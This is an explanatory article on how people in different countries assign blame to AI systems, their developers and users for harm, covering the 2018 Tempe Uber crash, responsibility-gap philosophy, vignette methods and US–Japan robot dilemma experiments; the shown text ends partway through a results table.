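# Cross-cultural differences in blaming AI agents, developers or users for harm

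## What it means to blame an AI system, its developer or its user

When an AI system causes harm, people may blame the system itself, the company that built it, the person using it, or several of them at once. Philosophers have argued for two decades about who deserves the blame. Psychologists have tried to measure whom people blame, and a few have asked people in more than one country the same questions. Their studies mostly cover the United States, Japan, Germany, China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore. The systems involved range from automated cars to AI agents, which act towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction.

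### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which was driving at the time. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

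The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It then switched between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The system registered a coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed the system to hold off braking for one second in such emergencies and leave the driver to respond, without alerting her. The alarm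 sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez, who had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Phone records showed that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down. Newsday (2023) reported that, according to her lawyers, she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticized Uber. The company had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving; in a Volvo simulation, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.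 It could check on its drivers by video but rarely did, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

So there are at least five candidates for blame:

- the automated driving system, which tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds and did not brake for her;
- Uber, which was both the developer (it built the system) and the deployer (it put the system into service);
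- Vasquez, who comes closest to being the user, the person in charge of the system on the occasion;
- Herzberg, who crossed unlawfully at night and whose blood tested positive for methamphetamine;
- the state of Arizona, which let companies test such cars with little oversight.

### Four senses of "responsible"

It is easy to say that all five were "responsible" and to mean something different each time.

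Causal responsibility means having brought about a harm, whether or not one is at fault. The NTSB investigates responsibility in this sense. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. It does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Readers may still take words like "failure" and "inadequate" in those reports as moral judgments.

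To be morally responsible for an outcome is to be a fit target of praise or blame for it. Most philosophers tie this responsibility to control. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drives carefully, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she is blameless for the damage, even though she was driving. Control is also at issue in the Vasquez case, from which *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, draws the question of whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when a car that has been driving itself suddenly needs help.

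Blame is the judgement that an agent deserves moral criticism for a harm. Psychologists measure this judgement, usually as a rating. People can mistakenly blame someone who was not morally responsible or excuse someone who was.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it may exist without moral fault. In the Tempe case, Uber and Vasquez fared very differently. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*. A prosecutor from a neighbouring county took over the criminal case because the local county had once run a safety campaign with Uber. In March 2019 she found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, and her office gave no further reasons, the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty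 to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The plea did not settle who was morally responsible. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had had "one job and one job only", while the defence lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee.

### The responsibility gap

Traditionally, responsibility for harm caused by a machine follows control over it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this rule with a candle. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down the house, the user is responsible, since everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Control passes from maker to user at a point marked by the operating manual or, for a candle, by common knowledge.

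Matthias thought that learning machines break this rule. One of his examples is a lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. Another is a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a child. The lift's manufacturer could not have predicted the stranding, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Better engineering would not remove the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some of its errors then.

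Three years later, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gave the version that Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls the classic statement. Sparrow imagines an autonomous military aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks who should be tried for the war crime. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they neither foresaw nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for children who have left home. The commanding officer might be held responsible, as officers are for artillery shells that land off target. But the more the aircraft actually chooses its own targets, which a shell cannot do, the less the officer controls what happens. Sparrow holds that the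 machine itself can be morally responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us to pity or remorse if the machine turned out to be innocent. He finds it hard to imagine a machine suffering in that way.

Kneer and Christen put the general argument into premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. A self-learning, autonomous system cannot bear moral responsibility for what it does.
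2. In some situations no human being (programmer, user or owner) can justly bear moral responsibility for what the system does.
3. So such a system can cause harm for which there is nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible.

The conclusion describes a responsibility gap. Sparrow argued that because of this gap, deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical, since fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

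Herzberg's death is a poor example of a responsibility gap, although it often comes up in this debate. The faults the NTSB singled out lay in rules Uber had built into the system, such as discarding an object's history whenever its label changed, and not in behaviour it had learned on the road. Uber later rewrote those rules, and in its own simulation the new software braked more than four seconds before impact. The difficulty in Tempe is that several parties had some control, and it is hard to say how much blame each deserves.

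Several philosophers think that the argument fails in general because a human being remains responsible. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that automated cars and military robots act in some sense, but treats their actions as part of a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage the machine. Supervisors sometimes have to answer for what their subordinates do, and the same can hold when the subordinate is a robot. A critic who doubts that present systems can collaborate with anyone can still hold people responsible for what they do with their tools.

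How well this works depends on who is supervising. It fits Tempe, where a person sat at the wheel and a company employed her. It is harder to apply to the Waymo robotaxi that struck a student, causing minor injuries, and became the subject of a 2026 NTSB investigation. Waymo classifies the car's system as Level 4, meaning that in the conditions it is built for, it does not rely on a person to take over. If such a car has a supervisor, it is the company, and one still has to say which people in the company fill that role.

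Writers also disagree about what exactly people are responsible for. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the stranding. Someone who thinks that releasing an unpredictable machine makes people responsible for whatever it then does will see no responsibility gap. Sparrow would say that this means punishing people for events they could not control. The argument seems to depend on this question more than on any fact about the technology.

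Other philosophers think a machine can itself be blameworthy. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human who cares only about profit, runs over a man lying in a dark lane because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, does the same thing for the same reasons. They argue that if indifference to morality is enough to make Travis blameworthy, it should be enough for Tesber. They define this indifference as a lack of desires for what is right or good. But a thermostat also lacks these desires and nobody blames it, so much depends on whether a machine has any desires at all.

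Altehenger and colleagues use "blame" to mean only a negative moral assessment and disapproval. Such blame does not imply that the machine deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation, so it closes the gap only for those who wanted nothing beyond disapproval. It would probably not apply to the Uber system, which never registered a pedestrian and so could not have been indifferent to one. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, takes seriously the stronger idea that robots could be fit to be punished. Sparrow answers any such proposal by arguing that a machine whose suffering mattered that much would be a moral person, and we would then have to grieve for it as we do for soldiers.

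Some of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "responsibility". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, as summarised by Kneer and Christen, distinguish four responsibility gaps. The culpability gap concerns who deserves blame or bears liability. The moral accountability gap arises when people cannot trace or explain how a complex system came to do what it did. The public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get such an explanation from a public agency. The active responsibility gap is forward-looking and concerns designers and users who may not be aware of their duties or willing to meet them. Matthias and Sparrow wrote about culpability, and psychologists who ask people to rate blame mostly study it too.

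### The retribution gap

In 2016 John Danaher, a legal philosopher, added a claim about human psychology to the argument. In Kneer and Christen's adapted version it continues like this:

4. People are retributivists: when an agent has caused harm, they want to hold somebody morally responsible and to punish them.
5. So where there is a responsibility gap, people will look for somebody to punish and find nobody who deserves it.

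This mismatch is the retribution gap. Danaher feared that people would settle on a scapegoat, and that if their wish for punishment went unmet often enough, they might lose trust in the rule of law. Kneer and Christen point out that people may wrongly blame a programmer or user who took every precaution, or may blame the robot and so let off a negligent human, which a manufacturer could encourage them to do. The second danger exists even without a responsibility gap, and those who think a human is always responsible have, if anything, more reason to worry about it.

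Vasquez seems to have been only partly a scapegoat. The NTSB's finding about her phone is hard to dismiss. But she was convicted and Uber was never charged, so a person who thinks Uber's decisions mattered more will think the blame was misplaced. Public comments about the crash are a separate source of evidence.

Danaher's premise about retribution and Sparrow's remark that we typically baulk at the idea of a machine being morally responsible are both empirical claims, so they cannot be checked by reflection alone. Kneer and Christen describe the experimental record as mixed: in some studies people judge an AI system less harshly than a human who does the same thing, and in others they blame it as much or more. Danaher's premise is about people in general, but if the wish to punish or the readiness to blame a machine varies between countries, so does the size of the retribution gap.

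### How a vignette experiment measures blame

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people judge a short invented story whose details the researchers vary at random. For example, a story might describe a delivery van that runs a red light and injures a cyclist. Half the readers learn that a human was driving, and the other half that an automated system was. Everyone then rates, from 1 to 7, how much blame the driver deserves, and perhaps also how much the company does. Because the researchers assign the versions at random, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way. If their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is due to the change in the story.

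The wording of the question matters because someone who reads "responsible" as "caused it" will answer differently from someone who reads it as "deserves criticism". Kneer and Christen, who based a vignette on Sparrow's bomber for readers in the United States, Japan and Germany, asked about causal and moral responsibility separately, partly to keep people from confusing the two. Researchers also have to choose between rating and allocation. If people rate each party separately, they can give both Vasquez and Uber the full 7. If they have to divide 100 points among the parties, giving more to Uber leaves fewer for the others.

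To compare countries, researchers translate the vignette and run the same experiment in each one. The results can differ in two separate ways, which the invented averages below illustrate.

| Average blame, from 1 to 7 (invented) | Human driver | Automated system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Country B, if only the level differs | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Country B, if only the pattern differs | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 |

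In the middle row, people in Country B give one point more blame than people in Country A, whether the driver is a human or an automated system. This is a level difference, and it doesn't show that the two countries differ in how they judge machines in particular, since people in both countries blame the automated system one point less than the human driver. It might not even reflect a difference in blame, because people in one country may be more willing to use the top of a scale.

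In the bottom row, the overall average is 4.5, as in Country A, but people in Country B rate human and machine the same. This is a pattern difference, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is one country's gap between human and machine minus the other's, which here is 1.0 minus 0.0, or 1.0. For the level difference, the same subtraction is 1.0 minus 1.0, or zero, because the gap stays the same if everyone in a country rates a point too high. So a claim that two cultures differ in how they blame AI, rather than in how much they blame in general, needs a pattern difference to support it.

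Researchers often report the size of a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings (their typical spread). For example, a one-point gap among ratings with a standard deviation of two points gives a d of 0.5.

Researchers comparing countries can randomly assign the story each person reads, but not the country that person grew up in. The volunteers in two countries may differ in age, schooling or experience with automated cars, and any of these could produce a difference that looks cultural. A study in a single country can show how people there judge humans and machines, but it cannot show a difference between cultures.

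## Why blame might differ between countries

Most theories of why people in different countries might blame AI differently began as theories of how people blame other people. Psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists developed them using cases such as careless cooks, speeding drivers and polluting factories. Applying them to AI requires a further assumption, and different assumptions can often lead the same theory to different predictions.

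### Individuals and groups

Menon, Morris, Chiu and Hong (1999) compared how American and Japanese newspapers covered "rogue traders", whose unauthorised deals had lost their firms fortunes. The American papers mentioned the trader more, while the Japanese papers referred more to the organisation. Readers in the United States and Hong Kong differed in the same way when they read about a badly adjusted member of a team. In another experiment, participants read about an act by either an individual or a group. Americans were more inclined to explain the individual's act by the individual's character, and Chinese participants were more inclined to explain the group's act by the group's character.

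In *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency*, Morris, Menon and Ames trace such results to inherited ideas about what can act. They argue that American culture sees agency (roughly, the capacity to pursue goals) mainly in individual people, while other cultures see it mainly in groups, or in nonhuman actors such as deities or fate.

So far this theory covers how people explain harm, not whom they blame for it. Someone who thinks the firm caused the loss might excuse everyone in it or blame a particular person. Zemba, Young and Morris (2006) took up this question in *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, starting from cases in which Japanese leaders took the blame for harm they had no known part in. After a Japan Air Lines jet crashed in 1985 and killed more than 500 people, the chief executive apologised and resigned before anyone had identified the cause. In 2002 the director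 of a Tokyo hospital resigned over the cover-up of a medical accident, although the director had taken the job only after the cover-up.

Zemba and colleagues propose that people in such cases first blame the organisation and then extend the blame to whoever represents it now, so that the leader serves as a proxy. They think people do this partly because an organisation is hard to punish, since it has "no soul to damn; no body to kick", a phrase they quote. This fits an earlier experiment by Zemba, in which blame for an organisation carried over to an innocent manager when punishing the organisation directly was difficult, but not when it was easy. Sparrow also objects to blaming machines because nobody can punish them, so people who reason by proxy might treat a machine's developer the way they treat a company's chief executive.

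To isolate proxy blame, the researchers wrote stories in which the leader could not have prevented the harm. In one story, a school cook leaves eggs out of the refrigerator and a pupil gets food poisoning. In one version of it, the principal joins the school only after the poisoning. The readers, 56 students at Stanford and 60 at Gakushuin University in Japan, rated responsibility from 1 to 4. The American students gave the new principal an average of 1.29, and the Japanese students gave 2.16. Their average ratings also differed for the school (2.94 and 3.84), but hardly at all for the cook (3.94 and 3.87).

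Both groups rated the cook about equally responsible, which suggests that the Japanese students were not simply giving everyone higher ratings. This is weak evidence, because both ratings were so near the top of the scale that there was no room for a difference. Zemba and colleagues therefore standardised the ratings to remove differences in how people use a scale, and the Japanese students still held the school and the principal more responsible. They were also more willing to cut the new principal's pay, so by "responsible" they probably did not just mean that a new principal should fix the problem.

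Another story gives better evidence because the pattern of judgments differed between countries. Two factories on a lake release wastes that are harmless separately but combine into a poison, which no scientist at the time could have predicted. The same two chief executives are in charge in every version, but the factories belong to separate companies, to companies that merged after the release, or to a single company all along. In each country, 81 students rated the executives' responsibility from 0 to 10, and the averages are shown below.

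| | Separate companies | Merged after the release | One company all along |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.93 | 4.96 | 7.22 |
| Japan | 6.93 | 8.41 | 8.22 |

A merger years after the release cannot have made the executives more at fault for it. The American students treated executives whose companies had merged much like the heads of separate companies, whereas the Japanese students treated them like the heads of one company.

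Zemba and colleagues split the American sample by ethnicity to check whether the Japanese students had answered as they did because they were thinking of Japanese law and companies. Asian Americans, like the Japanese students, blamed the executives more after a merger (6.14) than when the companies stayed separate (5.13), while European Americans blamed them less after a merger (3.91 versus 5.56). This suggests that the difference comes from people's cultural background rather than from national institutions, but the comparison included only about 25 Asian Americans and 32 European Americans, spread over three versions.

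Zemba and colleagues also surveyed 325 residents of Kashiwa, near Tokyo, about an employee who injures someone while speeding. The residents rated the company's responsibility at 3.52 out of 4 if he was driving for work, and at less than 2 if he was driving on a holiday. A robotaxi always operates for its company, so people who reason like this should blame the company for whatever the car does, and perhaps also a chief executive who joined after the company released the faulty software.

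The Japanese students blamed the school as well as the cook, so the theory doesn't predict that Japanese participants would blame the user less. The user could receive the same blame in both countries when participants rate each party separately, but should receive a smaller share in Japan when they divide a fixed total.

Distance from the harm may also matter. *The Ripple Effect* found in four studies that people from East Asian backgrounds were more aware than Westerners of the indirect, distant consequences of events such as a car accident, and that their judgements of responsibility reflected this. Developers are usually further from the harm than users, which is another reason to expect East Asians to blame developers more than Westerners do. However, none of the events studied involved a developer.

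### Roles and ranks

V. Lee Hamilton, Joseph Sanders and their colleagues focus less on groups and more on what a person's position requires. According to the model in *Universals in Judging Wrongdoing* (1983), people everywhere judge a wrongdoer both by the deed and by what someone in that role ought to have done, but how much weight they give to each differs between countries.

They tested the model by presenting stories with experimentally varied details to random samples of 600 residents of Yokohama and 640 of Kanazawa, and comparing the answers with those of 678 people in and around Detroit. Most of the Detroit results held in both Japanese cities. As predicted, though, the Japanese respondents gave more weight than the Americans to the actor's role and the social context, and less to the deed. These samples are better than the student samples used in most of this literature, but the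 surveys date from 1977 to 1979 and cover only one American metropolitan area.

In the Tempe crash, Vasquez's role was to watch the road. If Japanese respondents still weigh roles more heavily than Americans do, they should judge her more harshly for looking away, but not a robotaxi passenger who did the same. They might also put more weight on Uber's duties as her employer. The theory therefore predicts that a user's role will affect blame more in Japan, not that Japanese respondents will blame users more or less overall.

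In the same surveys, Japanese respondents favoured punishments that would restore the offender to the community, while Americans favoured ones that would isolate the offender. Danaher's premise that people want retribution may therefore fit Americans better. When a machine does harm, Japanese people might instead miss having someone who can apologise and make amends, which a company's president can do.

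Many users of AI are employees, and people may judge them differently from private users. *Corporate Crime through Citizens' Eyes*, which covers the United States, Russia and Japan, assumes that people see employees as having less autonomy at work than in private life, and that the company carries an extra burden that may grow with its size and power. In *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, Hamilton and Sanders (1995) presented four stories of workplace wrongdoing to random samples in Washington, Moscow and Tokyo. They varied the employee's rank and whether the employee acted alone, went along with colleagues or obeyed an order. Researchers could vary the same things in a vignette about a doctor or a safety driver whose employer requires the use of an AI system.

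Rank affects blame in countries other than Japan and the United States too. Willemsen, Newen and colleagues (2023), in *With great(er) power comes great(er) responsibility*, asked people in China, Germany, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States about two people of different rank who make a decision together. In all five countries, people blamed the higher-ranking person more and saw that person as more of a cause of what happened. The size of the effect depended on how people in each country think about hierarchies.

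Nyholm compares robots to supervised staff. If people also think of an AI agent as a subordinate, we would expect them to blame the person directing it more than the agent, and the gap to vary between countries. But they may not think of it this way. The hierarchies in *With great(er) power comes great(er) responsibility* came with duties to care for others, and few people think a navigation system owes them care or that they owe it any.

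### How much intention matters

When an AI system hurts someone, usually nobody meant it to. So the blame people assign should depend on how readily they excuse accidents.

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and two were Western (Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa). Participants heard stories about a theft, a punch, a poisoned village well and a forbidden food. In some versions, the man who did it acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants judged how bad the act was, how much he should be punished and how it would affect his reputation.

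Overall, intention or motive raised the odds of a judgement one point harsher fivefold, with the largest effect in the two Western societies. Barrett and colleagues found no significant effect across the stories as a whole among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Some societies judged a man who poisoned a well by mistake about as harshly as one who did it knowingly. But every society accepted self-defence and necessity as excuses for hitting someone, so none ignored a person's reasons altogether.

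People who care less about intentions have less reason to excuse a developer who took every precaution, or to excuse a machine because it has no intentions. Of the countries that dominate research on blame for AI, only the United States was in this sample, so the results aren't direct evidence about Japan, Germany or China. However, Barrett and colleagues cite the earlier comparison of Americans and Japanese as evidence that intentions mattered less to the Japanese.

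Barrett himself later argued against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about intentions. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) point out that the ten societies differed much more in which stories they judged harshly than in the overall weight they gave to intention. They also draw on *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015), which shows that Malagasy villagers expect incest to bring catastrophe whether or not the couple knew they were related. The same villagers carefully distinguish breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident from breaking it on purpose.

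Americans also disregard intentions in some situations. Barrett and Saxe cite experiments in which American students held a truck driver who hit a cyclist more liable if the trip was for business. In other experiments they cite, people held a driver more liable for an unforeseeable accident if the truck was carrying dangerous chemicals. Barrett and Saxe conclude that people everywhere pay less attention to intentions when judging an organisation or an inherently dangerous activity.

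Harm from AI often involves both. If Barrett and Saxe are right, countries might differ less in how they judge harm from a robotaxi than the theft of a bag. Any remaining difference might come from how dangerous people think the technology is. That perception can change within a few years, unlike the traditions behind most of these explanations.

### Animism and familiarity with robots

The best-known explanation specific to machines concerns religion. In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue that Buddhism and Shinto kept an older belief in animism, the idea that spirits or forces animate the nonhuman world. In Shinto, divinity can live in a mountain or a flower, so it is less strange to treat a robot as alive. Western religion and philosophy, by contrast, came to hold that humans have a kind of mind and worth found nowhere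 else in nature. Yam and colleagues think these ideas still affect people who no longer believe in them.

Yam and colleagues also suggest that Asians have had more exposure to machines. China, Japan and South Korea were the first, second and fourth largest markets for industrial robots when they wrote, and Japan has robot pets and robot-staffed hotels. But they concede that some studies comparing attitudes directly found that people in the East respond to robots more positively than people in the West, while others found that they respond less positively.

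In 2025, a team of psychologists in Canada published a larger comparison, about social chatbots. They showed people a friendly text conversation and said that one participant had felt a strong emotional connection to the other, who was either a human or a chatbot. Among 675 students at a Canadian university, both groups compared approved more of the human friendship, but the gap was larger for students of European descent (d = 1.26) than for those of East Asian descent (d = 0.88). The team then repeated the experiment with 984 adults in the United States, China and Japan. Americans again approved more of the human friendship (d = 0.60), while Chinese participants made little distinction (d = 0.18, which could be chance). The Japanese gap did not differ reliably from the American one. Compared with Americans, however, Japanese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more, relative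 to talking to a friend or a stranger.

So it is risky to treat "East Asia" as one place. The results also help to separate animism from familiarity as explanations. Both Chinese and Japanese adults were more inclined than Americans to attribute human qualities to technology, and this statistically accounted for part of the difference in how much they expected to enjoy a chatbot's company. Only the Chinese reported more exposure to advanced technology than the Americans, so familiarity is a poor explanation of the Japanese results. Animism does not explain the findings very well either, because the two groups of students in Canada differed in their attitudes to chatbots but not in their animist beliefs. The researchers also measured everything at one time, so enjoying chatbots may instead lead people to see them as more human.

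In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants saw a robot as more human-like than Americans did. None of this work covered harm, however, and seeing a machine as human-like could affect blame in at least two ways. If people credit a machine with desires and choices, they should find it easier to blame, as Altehenger and colleagues do with their heartless taxi. But people who feel warmly towards robots may forgive them more. In China and Japan, the first effect would raise blame for AI and the second would lower it.

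Esade's *How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences* summarises a review by Aaron Barnes, Yuanyuan Zhang and Ana Valenzuela, who conclude that people in individualistic cultures tend to see AI as external to the self, while people in collectivist cultures tend to see it as an extension of the self. This suggests that people in collectivist cultures would blame the user more, because they would see an AI agent's actions as closer to the user's own. That is in tension with the animist account, in which the machine is an agent in its own right.

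### The case for shared blame processes

In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) argue that blame should vary much less than all this suggests. They expect two other responses to differ between Japan and the United States. One is norm judgements about what a robot may or should do, which depend on a community's moral and religious traditions. The other is moral disqualification, the refusal to treat a robot as a possible target of moral judgement, which depends on local beliefs about what robots are. To blame someone, though, people have to work out who caused the harm, whether it was intentional, whether the agent could have prevented it and what reasons the agent had. They think people do this in much the same way everywhere.

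In earlier American experiments, people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. This may be because people can easily imagine themselves in the human's place and see why he held back, but find this hard with a robot. That difficulty has no obvious connection to nationality, so Komatsu and colleagues predicted the same gap in Japan and tested the prediction with a scenario about a runaway train in a coal mine.

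Research on human wrongdoing gives them considerable support. The Japanese and American students agreed about the cook, most of the Detroit findings held in Yokohama and Kanazawa, and all ten of the societies in Barrett's study accepted self-defence.

People can reason in the same way and still reach different verdicts because they start from different beliefs. Suppose two people both blame whatever caused a harm and could have prevented it. If only one of them thinks a company can act, they will disagree about whether to blame Uber. Moral disqualification, which means refusing to blame any robot, has a similar effect. If more Americans than Japanese refuse and rate a robot's blame as zero, average blame for robots will be lower in the United States, even if everyone else in the two countries judges identically.

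To separate the two possibilities, researchers can measure both the beliefs and the blame, then check whether the country difference disappears after adjusting for the beliefs. Zemba and colleagues did something like this with the factory story. Once they adjusted for how responsible people held the company, the difference in how Japanese and American students reacted to the merger was no longer significant, but most of the overall difference in blame for the executives remained. So the shared-process view may be right about how people blame without fully explaining why countries differ, at least when the target is a company's leader.

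The table shows what each theory implies for AI if people rate each party separately. An asterisk marks an extrapolation from research on human wrongdoing or on general attitudes to machines. The only entry without one is Komatsu and colleagues' prediction about robots.

| Theory | Blame of the AI | Blame of the developer | Blame of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective agency and proxy blame | No clear prediction* | Higher in Japan, and extends to the company's current leaders* | About the same in both countries* |
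| Roles | Depends on whether people see it as filling a role, such as driver* | Higher in Japan where the developer has a clear duty* | Higher in Japan if supervising the AI is the user's job* |
| Rank | Lower than for the person directing it, by an amount that varies between countries* | Higher if people see the developer as in charge* | Higher if people see the user as in charge* |
| Weight of intention | Higher where people excuse accidents less* | Higher where people excuse accidents less* | Higher where people excuse accidents less* |
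| Animism and familiarity | Higher in China and Japan if a human-like machine seems more at fault, lower if people forgive it more* | Lower if the AI takes some of the blame* | Lower if the AI takes some of the blame* |
| AI as an extension of the self | Lower in collectivist cultures* | No clear prediction* | Higher in collectivist cultures* |
| Shared blame processes | Same gap between robot and human in Japan and the United States, among people willing to blame a robot | Little difference where people agree on the facts and the duties* | Little difference where people agree on the facts and the duties* |

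## Robots in moral dilemmas and in war, judged in the United States, Japan and Germany

Komatsu and colleagues based their prediction about robots on a series of American experiments set in a coal mine. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and is about to crash into a wall. Whoever is at the control switch can send the train onto a side rail, which will save the four but kill another miner working there who can't hear the train. Some participants read that a repairman is at the switch, and others read that "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is. The story is a version of the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics about whether to kill one person to save several.

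The robot in this story works properly. It understands the situation and makes a choice, and people die whichever option it chooses. The story is therefore a good test of whether people will blame a machine at all, but it differs greatly from the Tempe crash, where the car never recognised that a pedestrian was in front of it.

### The American experiments

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, were the first to compare how people judge a human and a robot in the same moral dilemma. In two online experiments, 316 people read about a repairman or a robot that could switch a train to another track, sacrificing one miner to save several others. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more than the human if it didn't. Scheutz and Malle report in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* that, on a scale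 from 0 to 100, the repairman received average blame of 60 for switching the train and 12 for leaving it alone, while the robot received 40 and 29.

This pattern depended on details of the story. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, added drawings and found the pattern when the robot looked mechanical but not when it looked humanoid. They also mention that they could remove it by emphasising the victim, for example by writing that the robot would "direct the train toward the single miner". Scheutz and Malle gave 199 Americans a story in which hitting the single miner slows the train, so that his death is the means of saving the others. The average ratings were 41.6 for switching and 21.5 for not switching, and it made no difference whether the agent was a robot or a human.

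The pattern seems to be real. Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants that found an average effect of d = 0.25. But that effect is small, and since a change of wording can remove it, a translation could too. A previous Japanese study by Komatsu did not find it. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, neither the type of agent nor its decision affected how wrong the participants in that study thought the decision was. The study differed from the American ones in several other ways, so it could not show whether the two countries differ.

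### The switch story in Japan

For their new experiments, Komatsu and colleagues had one professional translator put the English story into Japanese and another, who hadn't seen the original, translate it back. They then compared the two English texts and revised the Japanese wherever the meaning had shifted. This procedure, called back-translation, can't ensure that the Japanese word for "blame" is exactly as harsh as the English one.

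The researchers recruited 548 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing service and kept the 503 who gave meaningful explanations of their answers. Participants read the story up to the point of decision and judged whether it would be morally permissible to switch the train (a norm judgement). They then learned what the agent did and rated its blame on a slider from "No blame at all" to "The most blame possible".

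Komatsu and colleagues expected norm judgements to differ, with Japanese participants more willing to let a robot switch the train than to let a human do so, and Americans treating the two alike. People in Japan tend to keep the same relationships throughout their lives, and an earlier study of 42 countries had linked this to a greater reluctance to sacrifice one person for several. The researchers thought this reason for reluctance was unlikely to apply to robots.

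The Japanese participants did make this distinction, with 64.7 percent finding it permissible for the robot to switch the train, compared with 54.8 percent for the human. But when Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 127 Americans from the 2015 study, they found a gap of similar size (73.5 and 65.4 percent), although in that small sample it could be due to chance. So this experiment gave no sign of a difference in norms between the countries.

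The Japanese participants also blamed the robot more than the human for not switching the train (averages of 30.4 and 22.0, d = 0.30), but blamed the two about equally for switching it. Komatsu and colleagues were comparing these results with American data collected years earlier, so they ran another experiment in both countries at the same time.

### The chute story in both countries

In the new story, the agent can stop the runaway train by opening a chute that drops a cart onto the track, but a miner working behind the cart will fall through with it and die. Komatsu and colleagues chose this story because fewer people approve of intervening in it, which makes it more of a dilemma. After exclusions, the sample included 786 students in Japan and 499 American online workers.

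This time the norm judgements differed as predicted. In Japan, 50.6 percent thought it permissible for the robot to open the chute and 39.7 percent for the human, while the American figures were 54.8 and 56.8 percent. This pattern difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Komatsu and colleagues suggest that a harder dilemma reveals differences that an easier one hides. They may be right, but the prediction failed in one experiment and was only narrowly supported in the other, so it needs another test.

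The main result for blame was that American participants gave higher ratings than Japanese participants, averaging 36.5 and 26.6 across human and robot agents. We can't tell from these averages whether the Japanese participants thought less badly of the agents or just avoided the top of the scale. The gap between the countries was larger when the agent opened the chute than when it didn't, so scale use is probably not the whole explanation. That pattern concerns how people judge the two decisions rather than how they judge machines.

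Participants in both countries tended to blame a robot more than a human for not intervening. The table below compares this result with the earlier ones. Komatsu and colleagues combine the two countries in the averages they report for the chute story.

| Average blame, from 0 to 100 | Human intervenes | Robot intervenes | Human holds back | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 29 |
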